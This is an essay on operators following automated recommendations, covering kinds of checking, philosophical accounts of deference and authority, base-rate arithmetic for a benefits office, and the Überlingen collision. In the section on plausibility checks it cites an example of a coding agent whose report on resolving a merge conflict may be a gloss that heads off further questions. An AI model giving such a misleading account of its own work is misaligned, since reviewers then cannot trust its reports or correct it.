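# Following automated recommendations without re-checking them

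## Recommendations, operators and kinds of checking

An automated recommendation is a belief or action that a machine proposes and a person may accept, change or reject. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and whose acceptance puts it into effect, such as a radiologist with a marked scan, a loan officer with a credit score, or a programmer whose coding assistant has proposed deleting a folder. Operators can work through the case again, or they can act on the recommendation because the system produced it. Philosophers have written a lot about acting on another's word, mostly the word of human authorities and experts. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have measured how often operators rely on recommendations in this way and with what results. Some statutes also reserve certain decisions for a person.

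### What a machine can recommend

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a scheme for describing automation that later work has often used. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) summarises it as four functions that a machine can take over (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out), each to a degree between 1 and 10. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human, so the operator has nothing to accept or reject at either level. Recommendations fall between these levels, mostly in the selection of decisions. According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), the human there typically has to either comply with the machine's proposal or not.

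The oldest form is the alarm. A ground proximity warning sounds in the cockpit when an aircraft comes too close to terrain, and the pilot either pulls up or judges the warning false. A pilot who hears no warning may assume that the way ahead is clear, even though there is no message to accept or reject. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* describes a move from these warnings to automatic collision avoidance, which takes control if the pilot does not and informs the pilot afterwards. This is level 7 on the scale, where the pilot is no longer an operator in the sense used here.

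A classification puts the case into one of a few categories, such as "grant" and "refuse". The operator can accept or reverse it, but usually cannot see how close the case was to another category. A risk score is a number, which does not amount to a recommendation until someone decides what should follow from it. If the agency has set a cut-off, the score works as a classification that also shows how far the case is from the cut-off. Otherwise, the operator decides what to do about a score of, say, seven out of ten. A ranked list gives the operator more options to choose from, but an option missing from the list is hard to notice. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes a smart home that lists recommended tasks and services, and the user can pick one or modify it.

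Written advice from a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, gives the operator even more freedom, since they can take half of it, ask a further question or rewrite the whole. It is also harder to learn from experience how far to believe it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts a chatbot with a washing machine that consistently underestimates how long its cycle will take. The owner soon learns to allow for the error. A chatbot may represent its subject faithfully in one answer and not in the next, so no fixed correction will work. Its answers also often come with what looks like an explanation, which can increase people's trust even when the explanation's content is random.

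Lastly, a software agent, a program that plans and carries out steps on a user's behalf, may stop and propose its next action. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that several coding agents ask a person to approve or deny a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system) when the person has no realistic way to assess the consequences in the time available. The person still has full formal power to refuse. It also matters whether the operator can change a proposal. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) envisions advisories that the human can modify as well as approve or deny. Without that option, an operator must either reject a nearly right proposal entirely or accept it with its flaw.

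### Four ways to check

In a merits check, the operator works through the reasons for and against the recommendation in the case at hand. For example, a benefits officer whose screen shows "refuse" beside a claim might open the file, read the payslips and the tenancy agreement, apply the rules and reach her own answer. This takes more time than any other kind of check, and it is the only kind that directly addresses whether the claimant qualifies.

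A merits check can also cover only part of a recommendation. Lumbroso reports having AI agents build a mobile application on a platform whose programming language and conventions he did not know. He could test whether the finished application supported each task named in the specification. He could also read and challenge the agents' reasons for their technical choices, but only someone else could have verified them. This is his own account, offered as an illustration, but people who supervise work outside their training must often be in the same position.

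Alternatively, the officer can check the system instead of the claim, by asking whether it has been tested on claims of this type and whether it has known faults. This is a credentials check, which establishes that the source is reliable and working within its domain without deriving its answer again. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) lists conditions under which a user should withhold or reconsider deference, and two of them fit here: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, or there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error. Suppose the vendor tested the program only on claims from employees, and the claimant is self-employed. The officer then has a reason to withhold deference before reading any payslips, though she does need to know enough about the case to tell which domain it falls in. One credentials check can serve for thousands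 of cases, but it cannot show which of them the system got wrong.

Much checking is probably only a glance for plausibility. The officer looks at the output and any summary with it, and asks herself whether anything seems odd. She will catch a refusal on grounds of pension age when the claimant is 34, but not an error that looks like a right answer. Lumbroso gives the example of a coding agent that reports having resolved a merge conflict, a clash between two edits to the same file, by keeping the newer version. The report reads the same whether it is true or a gloss that heads off further questions. To tell which it is, a reviewer needs a record of what changed and why the newer version was the right one to keep.

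An office log may record a glance and a check of the merits in the same way, as a click on "approve", so the click alone doesn't show which took place. Lumbroso criticizes many arrangements for human oversight because a person who understands nothing about the output can satisfy them. He adds, fairly, that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, provided the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

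The remaining kind of check is an audit of outcomes, done after the decisions have taken effect, which compares a batch of past outputs with what turned out to be true. It usually comes too late to help the claimant in front of the officer, but it provides the figures that the next credentials check depends on and can reveal patterns that no single file shows. Lumbroso discusses felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways when defendants had identical risk scores. The state did not require judges to record their reasons, and the pattern became visible only when a later econometric study analyzed the sentences in aggregate.

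Audits can also miss wrongful refusals. If the benefits office pays someone who does not qualify, the mistake may surface at the next review. But if it wrongly turns away someone who does not appeal, the mistake will not appear in the data unless an auditor re-examines the files for a sample of refusals. A good audit therefore includes merits checks, carried out late and on a sample.

### Deference and its neighbours

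Deference means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without checking its merits. In *Expert Deference About The Epistemic and Its Metaepistemological Significance*, Palmira uses a stricter definition with three conditions: a person makes a judgement, their only grounds for it are that somebody else says so, and they sincerely consider the other person better placed to answer. In Palmira's example, Samuel wants to know where Saguenay is and asks Christine, whom he considers good at geography. She tells him it is in Quebec, and he judges that it is. Deference doesn't require prior disagreement, since people can defer on questions they have never thought about.

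An operator's deference can depart from this pattern, because she may adopt a course of action rather than a belief. The officer may enter "refuse" because her instructions are to follow the system, while privately doubting that the claimant is ineligible. She also still defers if she does a credentials check, confirming that the program works well on claims like this one, and then follows its recommendation without checking the file, though she may have excellent reason to do so.

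Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. They use "reliance" for behaviour, and a person can trust a machine without relying on it. An operator, for example, may have no time to engage a machine she trusts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person may also have to rely on a system she does not think highly of. An officer trusts the program without deferring to it if she believes it is excellent but reads every file because her manager insists on it. Many philosophers ask more of trust than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Annette Baier's view that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed, as an owner is when her alarm clock breaks. On that view, it is doubtful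 whether anyone trusts a benefits program.

The alarm clock also separates reliance from deference, since its owner plans her morning around it but it recommends nothing to her. Experimenters use "reliance" more narrowly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as the probability that a person chooses the machine's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. Even this definition does not isolate deference. Suppose the officer first decides "grant", sees "refuse" on the screen, reopens the file and finds a payslip for a second income she had overlooked. If she then changes her answer because of the payslip, an experimenter would still record an instance of reliance.

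Agreement is weaker still, and means only that two answers are the same. An officer who finishes the file, writes "grant" and then sees "grant" on the screen has agreed with the system without deferring to it. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports two separate measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer.

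*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer to a system of the authority to execute a task on the user's behalf, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. If the benefits office lets the program pay claims that no officer ever sees, it has delegated those decisions, and there is no recommendation for anyone to adopt. Software agents can alternate between carrying out delegated tasks and making recommendations. A traveller who tells an agent to book a trip delegates, but if the agent stops and proposes a particular hotel, she is an operator again and can check the proposal or defer to it.

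None of these words implies a mistake. Researchers use the term automation bias for the mistaken case, in which people rely on automated output more than its reliability and the available evidence warrant. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds accumulating evidence of this bias.

### A benefits office with 1,000 claims

The office is imaginary, but agencies in many countries use similar systems. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that government fraud-detection algorithms have led to false accusations against thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs as a result. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims, of which 40 are ineligible. For each claim, the system shows the officer "grant" or "refuse". It shows "refuse" for 90% of the ineligible claims and 5% of the eligible ones.

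| | Ineligible claims | Eligible claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| System returns "refuse" | 36 (right) | 48 (wrong) | 84 |
| System returns "grant" | 4 (wrong) | 912 (right) | 916 |
| All claims | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The system is right on 36 + 912 = 948 claims, or about 95%. An officer who worked through every file herself and made no mistakes would agree with it 948 times without ever deferring to it.

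The table contains two kinds of error. A wrong refusal leaves an eligible person without money, and is called a false positive because the system has flagged a problem that is not there. A wrong grant, or false negative, pays someone who does not qualify. Of the 84 refusals, 48 (57%) are wrong, compared with 4 of the 916 grants (about 0.4%).

A system with a 5% error rate on eligible claims can be wrong in most of its refusals if the base rate, the share of all claims that are ineligible, is low. Here eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones by 24 to 1, so 5% of the eligible claims is more than 90% of the ineligible ones. Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before the system runs, the odds that a claim is ineligible are 1 to 24. The system is 18 times as likely to refuse an ineligible claim as an eligible one (90% divided by 5%), so the odds after a refusal are 18 to 24, or 3 to 4. A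 refusal therefore raises the probability that a claim is ineligible from 4% to 3 in 7, or about 43%, which means the refusal is still more likely to be wrong than right.

If 400 of the 1,000 claims were ineligible and the system were otherwise unchanged, it would return 390 refusals, 360 of them right. Fewer than 8% of refusals would then be wrong, even though overall accuracy would have fallen to 93%. The accuracy measured in one office may therefore be a poor guide to how often refusals are right in another. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* uses the same arithmetic to explain why doctors do not screen whole populations for rare diseases, because even a highly accurate test will produce more false positives than true ones. It also gives the example of the Welsh police, who ran facial-recognition software on footage from cameras across Cardiff during the 2017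 Champions League final.

Overall accuracy is also limited as a guide because it counts every error equally, whoever bears it. A rule that granted every claim unread would be right 960 times in 1,000, making it more accurate than the system, but it would never find an ineligible claim. Whether checking the merits of all 84 refusals is worth the officer's time depends on how long the reading takes and how much harm a wrong refusal does, and the table shows neither.

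So whether the officer should follow the system's output depends on what that output is, not just on the system being 95% accurate. If it is "grant", she can follow it without checking the file and expect to be wrong about once in 229 claims. If it is "refuse" and she knows nothing more about the case, she will more often than not turn away someone who qualifies by following it.

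## Reasons that come from the source and not from the content

An officer who enters "grant" because the system is almost always right about grants has a reason that comes from the system's record rather than the claimant's file, and it would apply equally to the next claim. Philosophers of law call such reasons content-independent. They developed the idea to explain orders and laws, and it only partly fits a machine's recommendation.

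H.L.A. Hart coined the term "content-independent" for such reasons. His 1982 essay "Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons", which appeared in Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (Hart, 1997), contrasts orders with ordinary reasons. Someone who is cold has a reason to close the window, because that will keep out the cold, but this reason does not support opening it. A commander can order many unrelated acts and intend each order to be a reason for doing whatever it names. The commander also intends the order to cut off the hearer's own deliberation. Hart took this second feature from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and noted that it closely resembles what Joseph Raz had already called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

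Hart acknowledged that this has limits. People may accept a commander's word in some areas of conduct but not in others, and nobody can validly promise to do something immoral.

### Changing the content, then the source

Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* gives a test for whether a reason comes from the source and not from the content. A parent tells a child to go to bed. The child would have had an equally strong reason to obey if the parent had said "eat your peas" instead, but no such reason if a stranger had said to go to bed. Changing the content changes only which act the reason favours. The table shows the test's results for five cases.

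| | Same source, different content | Same content, different source |
|---|---|---|
| A man promises to lend his ladder | Had he promised his drill, he would have had to lend that | His brother's promise would not bind him |
| A sergeant orders a recruit to sweep the yard | An order to sweep the stairs would bind equally | A passer-by's order would not |
| A friend asks for help with her garden | A request for help with her fence would also be a reason, though one may decline | A stranger's request would be a weaker reason, or none |
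| A doctor advises taking a drug | Her advice to take another drug would support taking that one | The same advice from someone with no medical knowledge would not |
| Two colleagues agree to toss a coin for the first week of leave | The opposite result would bind them too | A toss that nobody had agreed to would settle nothing |

The doctor's advice also seems to give a content-independent reason, but it differs from the sergeant's order. If the drug does not work, the patient had no good reason to take it, though he had good reason to think he did, whereas the recruit may have to sweep the yard even if it is clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes the doctor as a theoretical authority, whose judgement is a reason to believe something, unlike practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. So the patient has a content-independent reason to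 believe that the drug will help, and he takes it because he wants to get well, which is an ordinary reason.

At the other extreme, the coin toss provides no information about who should go on leave first. The result matters only because the colleagues agreed to abide by it. A source can therefore give people a reason to act without being right about anything.

### Rival definitions

Raz defined a content-independent reason as one with no direct connection to the action it supports. Paul Markwick objected that almost any reason would then qualify. For example, if maximising utility (doing the most good overall) is a reason to do an act, it is a reason whatever the act is. Yet philosophers usually treat utility as a clear example of a reason that depends on content.

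Adams answers by limiting the idea to reasons that involve a container, something whose content one could replace. Orders and cups are both containers. A woman may have a reason to drink from a cup, whatever is in it, because it was a gift from someone she loves. The distinction does not apply to the fact that exercise improves health, or to facts about utility, because they have no content to replace in this sense.

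Flanigan, in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, concedes more to Markwick, accepting that content-independence is not peculiar to legal reasons. For Flanigan, to call a reason content-independent is to say what grounds it, meaning what gives someone that reason. Two facts are needed: the law demands the act, and the law has some further property, such as a democratic origin, that gives its demands force. Flanigan imagines a king whose dictates bind his subjects and are recorded in both an official codebook and a private observer's notebook. Subjects can say that they must not do something because the codebook forbids it, since they mean the king's dictates. The notebook may be just as accurate, but it doesn't help explain why the act is forbidden.

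Flanigan counts threats as clear cases of content-independence, because a robber's victim has the same reason to comply whether the robber demands a wallet or a watch. Adams points out that the penalty is also part of a threat's content, and that the reason to comply nearly vanishes if the robber threatens a weak poke in the arm instead of death. The two accounts disagree because Flanigan varies the demand and Adams varies the penalty.

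As Adams reports it, *On Content-Independent Reasons* (Sciaraffa 2009) holds that a person has a content-independent reason when somebody intends her to act because of that very intention, and the intention is a reason for her to do so. Adams replies with the case of a man who works for his mother's investment fund and advises her to buy a stock. He wants her to buy it because he thinks it is good. She knows it is bad, but buys it to improve their relationship, and would have bought any other stock he had named. Her reason depends on who gave the advice and not on what he advised, although he never intended that. This seems a good counterexample. If Adams is right, we can ask whether a program's output can be a reason of this kind without first deciding whether the program has intentions.

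Gur (2011), in *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?*, distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "content-independent reason". In the strong sense, the bare fact that an authority requires an act is a reason to do it. In the weak sense, the reason depends on something good about the source, such as a fair procedure or better knowledge, and not on the merits of the act. Gur illustrates the weak sense with Raz's example of a chess club whose committee limits each member to three guests. Members should keep to the limit because it is good for a committee to run the club, even if a limit of three has no merit of its own.

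Gur argues that no one can create reasons "out of thin air" by requiring things, so only the weak sense can describe the reasons people actually have. The strong sense does describe how people often think. A driver asked why she stopped at a red light will probably just point at the light. An officer who says "the system says so" is giving the same kind of answer, and there should be a further explanation of why the system deserves to be followed.

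### The objection that acting on say-so abandons judgement

Some philosophers doubt that there could be anything further to say. Their argument has two parts, one about reasons and one about responsibility.

1. Only the merits of an act, such as its effects, can count for or against doing it.
2. The fact that somebody said to do it is extraneous to those merits.
3. So that fact is not a reason to do it.
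4. People are responsible for their actions, and must therefore act on their own assessment of right and wrong each time.
5. Someone who does a thing because she was told to has not acted on her own assessment of it.
6. So she has failed in her duty, even if the act happens to be right.

Adams identifies the first part as one source of philosophical anarchism, the view that citizens have no general duty to obey the law as such. The second part comes from Robert Paul Wolff. His target is the state, which *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (Wolff 1970) defines as a group of persons with supreme authority in a territory. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, he demands a personal moral assessment "in each instance of action", which would also cover an officer acting on an automated recommendation.

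The first premise is too narrow, because a fact outside an act can change the act's effects. Gur gives the example of a rule that everyone must drive on the right. Driving on the right has no merit in itself, but it prevents collisions once others follow the rule. In other cases, being told to do something is evidence that it has merits the hearer cannot see, as with the doctor. The sceptic is right that a bare demand gives no reason, and Flanigan and Gur both accept this, but they deny that the demands people ought to follow are ever bare.

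Flanigan also thinks the anarchist's conclusion is appealing partly because of a false choice between a law that always settles what to do and one that gives no reason at all. A demand can be one reason among others, which may be outweighed in one case and make the difference in another.

As for the second part, deciding whom to follow also takes judgement. Adams compares the subjects of an authority with novices choosing an expert. They cannot assess the expert's work directly, so they look at qualifications, the opinions of other experts and the expert's track record. A person who does this has assessed the source instead of the act. Wolff can exclude this only by requiring a fresh assessment every time, which would take a great deal of work. Adams notes that ordinary citizens have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate the many complex laws that apply to them. Raz goes further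 and argues that following an authority can be the better way to act on one's own reasons. It is also unclear how strict Wolff meant the duty to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it inviolable, while *A Critique of Pure Anarchism* (2020) reports him as holding that people are "normally" obliged to remain autonomous, which leaves room for exceptions.

Even so, these replies do not justify every act of deference, because following the system can be a good policy without being right in a particular case. Gur discusses a driver who meets a red light in the desert and can see for miles that nobody is coming. A habit of obeying the law may be worth having, and it may lead her to stop, but she has no real reason to stop there. An officer who has just read a file and knows that the claimant qualifies is in much the same position if she enters "refuse" because that is what the screen shows.

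The content of an order can also count against its source. A law that brought back slavery would bind nobody. Adams argues that the law's content matters indirectly, by showing the government's judgement to be so poor that it loses its authority. Its later commands would then fail to bind as well. A slightly unjust law does not remove the government's authority, and may still bind.

### Counsel, command and the employer's rule

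In *Leviathan*, Hobbes warns against using grammar to tell a command from counsel. Both a commander and an adviser may say "do this", so the hearer has to consider who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. A commander expects the hearer to act on the commander's will alone, while an adviser argues from the benefit to the hearer. People can be obliged to obey a command, for example because they have covenanted to do so, but not to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it is their own.

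The word "refuse" on the benefits officer's screen is counsel, even though it looks like an order and may come without reasons, because the program has no authority over staff. Its output is only evidence. With the figures used earlier, a refusal raises the probability that a claim is ineligible from 4% to about 43%, which is a good reason to open the file but a poor reason to turn the claimant away. Even if the program applied the benefit regulations perfectly, it would be like the notebook in Flanigan's example. Its refusals would all be correct because of the regulations and the facts about each claimant, not because the program issued them.

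Hobbes said that nobody has to follow counsel because the person who ignores it bears the harm. This reason does not quite fit the officer, since ignoring good advice would harm the claimant or the taxpayer. She may therefore have a duty to them, though not to the program, to take the output seriously.

Hobbes adds that if a man covenants to follow counsel, it turns "into the nature of a command". An employer can make a similar change by instructing officers to enter whatever the system shows. The officer then has a reason to enter "refuse" that does not depend on how good the evidence is. By Adams's test, this reason comes from the employer, because she would have the same reason to follow a different program if the office bought one and kept the instruction. If the office kept the program but withdrew the instruction, she would have only the evidence to go on. The program only determines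 what the employer's instruction requires in each case, much as the coin does for the two colleagues. But neither colleague had a better claim to the first week before the coin landed, whereas the claimant either qualified or did not before the system ran.

The manager may have good reasons for the instruction, such as a backlog or officers treating similar claims differently. Like the reasons for letting the committee run the chess club, these have no bearing on whether a particular claimant qualifies. So "the system is usually right" and "we have to follow the system" are different justifications. Poor accuracy figures would directly undermine the first, but they would undermine the second only if they showed that the manager should not have given the instruction or had no authority to give it.

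A milder rule lets officers depart from the system's recommendations if they justify each departure in writing. The decision stays with the officer, but disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Of the system's 84 refusals, 48 are wrong. If the officer accepts them all, she writes nothing, but if she reads every file and corrects all 48, she must also write 48 notes for the manager, which takes 12 hours at 15 minutes each. The rule doesn't require her to refuse anyone, but it gives her a reason to accept refusals that has nothing to do with the claims. Requiring a note on every case the system flags, whichever way she decides, would remove the difference in paperwork.

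It also matters why the officer complies. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, describes a robber's order as a request backed by a threat. If the officer follows the rule only because she is afraid of losing her job, the rule is also a request backed by a threat for her. But if the manager is entitled to set procedures and the officer accepted the job on those terms, she has a duty to follow the rule even when nobody would notice a breach. Most workplace rules probably involve both the threat and the duty.

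A manager's authority has limits too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a manager's directive can displace an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, but the manager's authority may not extend to an objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. So the benefits officer may have to accept a procedure she thinks clumsy, but that doesn't mean she must turn away someone she knows is eligible. Flanigan makes a related point about the judge Lemuel Shaw, who had to decide whether to order Thomas Sims returned to slavery under the Fugitive Slave Act. The statute might have settled the legal question, but Shaw was also deciding whether to send a man back into slavery, and the statute could not settle that. The officer who enters "refuse" as instructed is likewise deciding whether a particular person goes without money.

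## When following an authority serves the person who follows

The officer agreed to follow the manager's procedures when she took her job. Most people under an authority have made no such agreement, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz looked for a justification that would not depend on one. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority can help people do what they already have reason to do. The usual argument for following an automated recommendation is similarly that people do better with the system than without it.

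### The arbitrator

Raz models authority on an arbitrator. Suppose a customer and a builder disagree about the price of a new floor and agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. The contract price was £1,000. The arbitrator takes off £300 because the work was a month late, adds £100 for extra materials, and rules that the customer owes £800.

Raz's dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that apply to the people under it independently of the directive and that bear on what they should do in the circumstances. In the arbitration, these reasons include the delay and the materials, which affected what the customer owed before anyone appointed an arbitrator. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, points out that the arbitrator must take these reasons into account, but that the ruling binds both sides even if the arbitrator weighs them wrongly.

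According to the normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that somebody has authority over a person is to compare two policies she could adopt. She can accept the alleged authority's directives as binding and try to follow them, or she can try to follow the reasons that apply to her directly. If she is likely to comply better with those reasons by following the directives, the authority is legitimate for her. A customer who always overrates her own grievances would probably pay nearer the right amount by accepting rulings than by working out each bill herself.

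According to the pre-emption thesis, the ruling replaces the reasons on which the arbitrator was supposed to base it. The customer now has a reason to pay £800, and the delay no longer counts separately. If she deducted another £300 because the work was late, she would count the delay twice, once through the ruling and once through her own deduction. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that Raz compares this to a legal doctrine under which the parties cannot reopen a matter that a competent court has decided. The ruling does not replace reasons that the arbitrator was not supposed to weigh. If the customer discovers that the builder bribed the arbitrator, she can act on that without counting anything twice.

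Moore sets out Raz's terms for this. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Together with a reason to do what the directive requires, it forms a protected reason. A protected reason is also pre-emptive if the reasons it excludes are the ones the directive depends on.

Moore also distinguishes three things that "excluding" a reason could mean: not acting on it, not thinking about it, or treating it as having no bearing on what is right. Raz meant only the first. The customer may think about the delay as often as she likes, as long as she doesn't pay less because of it. But an operator who reads every file and then enters the system's answer anyway saves no time. To save time she must also stop reading the files, which Raz's definition doesn't require. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, suggests that the definition at least permits her to stop,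 since thinking about reasons she may not act on would be pointless.

### Authority over some people on some questions

The normal justification thesis compares an authority with a particular person on a particular range of questions, so the same authority can be legitimate for one person and not for another. In Raz's example, a pharmacologist may know more than the legislature about which drugs are safe. If she has a rare condition that an illegal drug would treat, she does better to decide for herself. But on road safety or building standards, she is in the same position as everyone else. Philosophers call this kind of justification piecemeal, and it leads Raz to doubt that any state has all the authority it claims.

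The thesis can also support following some of a system's outputs but not others. In the benefits office, 912 of the 916 grants are right, and few officers could beat that by reading the files, so the thesis supports following the system when it returns "grant". Only 36 of the 84 refusals are right. An officer who read those 84 files and decided just half of them correctly would get 42 right, six more than the system, so the thesis does not support following it when it returns "refuse".

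Raz adds two further conditions. The first, the independence condition, excludes questions on which it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man than he would choose for himself. He should still choose his own. The second condition is that people must be able to know where an authority's scope begins and ends. If they cannot tell which directives they would do well to follow, the authority does not help them, however good its directives are.

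### The collision at Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, called TCAS or ACAS, that works independently of equipment on the ground. It first warns the crew that another aircraft is near. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) defines a resolution advisory as an indication "recommending a manoeuvre". It is therefore an automated recommendation, and the pilots are its operators.

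On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working at two screens while his colleague rested, and he was also trying to bring in a delayed Airbus. He did not know that maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute.

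| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend as TCAS advises "climb" | TCAS advises "descend", and the captain complies |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent, which the controller does not hear |
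| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises "increase climb", but the descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. A copilot with no duties on the flight, sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The captain's instructions did not clearly rank the two sources he was choosing between. According to the BFU, the description of TCAS in the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The airline's regulations prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but did not cover what to do when the controller contradicted one. International rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. In Raz's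 terms, the knowability condition failed because the crew could not tell from the rules whether TCAS or the controller had authority.

One possible reason for a pilot to follow the advisory instead of the controller is speed. The aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots (about 1,300 km/h) in darkness, too fast to avoid each other by sight, and the controller's first instruction took almost eight seconds to say. Another reason is that TCAS has better information. According to *ACAS*, a set of guidance for controllers, TCAS altitude data are more accurate than radar, and TCAS reassesses each advisory every second. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was ahead to their left.

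Neither of these explains the collision, however. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have prevented it if TCAS had not reacted. His plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level, whereas TCAS's was for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Either plan would have worked, but the aircraft collided because the Tupolev followed the controller's and the Boeing followed TCAS's, so both descended.

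The main reason to follow an advisory is therefore that it coordinates the two crews. TCAS issues complementary advisories, so a pilot who hears "climb" can expect that the other pilot is hearing "descend", and neither has time to ask. The controller could not know what TCAS had advised, and he missed the Boeing crew's report because other calls overlapped it. Like the coin toss between two colleagues, an advisory settles who does what, but it also has to be right about where the aircraft are.

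The pharmacologist's exemption does not apply when the purpose of following an authority is coordination. An exceptional pilot might judge many encounters better than TCAS, but she cannot exempt herself for that reason, because the other crew's manoeuvre is only safe if she makes hers. Quigley observes that the value of coordination is not piecemeal in the way that the value of expertise is. He also argues that coordinating people is not enough to give a body authority, since a tyranny can do it by force.

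### The rule and its exception

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to obey a resolution advisory whatever the controller told them before, during or after it. The European Commission wrote a duty of this kind into its 2011 regulation, which also calls the advisory a recommendation. Under the current British text, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite sense. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from any others the manoeuvre affects.

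This rule meets the knowability condition about as well as any rule could. *ACAS Bulletin 22*, which discusses pilots who manoeuvred too early, explains that they must obey the controller until an advisory sounds, even after a warning of nearby traffic, and must then obey the advisory. Pilots do not have to judge how reliable TCAS is on a given flight, because they can hear when to start obeying it.

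Pilots may disregard an advisory if following it would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft, but not merely because they think the manoeuvre unnecessary. EASA's *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned that some crews might read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they could see outside. The aircraft they see may be the wrong one, according to an operations manual that a pilot quoted on an internet forum in *From our Operations Manual Part A (EU-OPS)*. Under the same manual, warnings of a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and nearby ground take priority over TCAS. FlightGlobal reported advice from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that even an aircraft that can hardly climb any further should climb "at least a little" and never descend against the advisory.

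The exception for a stall fits Raz's account well. According to *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, the system detects a risk of collision by projecting the paths of the aircraft in straight lines. That projection does not take an imminent stall into account, so a pilot who responds to a stall warning is not counting any reason twice.

TCAS works independently of air traffic control, so it cannot have taken the controller's instruction into account. The double-counting argument, which explains why the customer may not deduct the £300 again, therefore cannot explain why the pilot must ignore the instruction. The explanation has to be coordination. If some pilots followed the controller and others followed TCAS, no crew could rely on the other aircraft to do its part. The rule gives pilots an exclusionary reason, but for the controller's instruction that reason is not pre-emptive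 in Raz's strict sense.

The rule requires the pilot to follow the machine but also leaves her responsible for the result. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* states that nothing in the regulation relieves the pilot-in-command of responsibility for taking the action that will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on advisories.

### Better judgement and the right to command

Stephen Darwall objects that the normal justification thesis confuses having good reason to follow someone's instructions with being under that person's authority. He imagines a financial adviser whose clients would do better by following her instructions than by making their own investment decisions. They would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to demand obedience, and they do not have to answer to her if they disobey. Darwall holds that authority requires both, so on his view the adviser's better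 judgment does not give her authority over her clients.

Raz replies that a duty need not be owed to whoever issues the directive. For Raz, someone has a duty when she has a reason that applies whatever she wants and that excludes competing reasons. The thesis is meant to establish only a duty in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Raz could treat the adviser's instructions as conditional on the client wanting more money, which she is free not to want. The client may also have good reason to run her own finances, even badly, in which case the independence condition fails.

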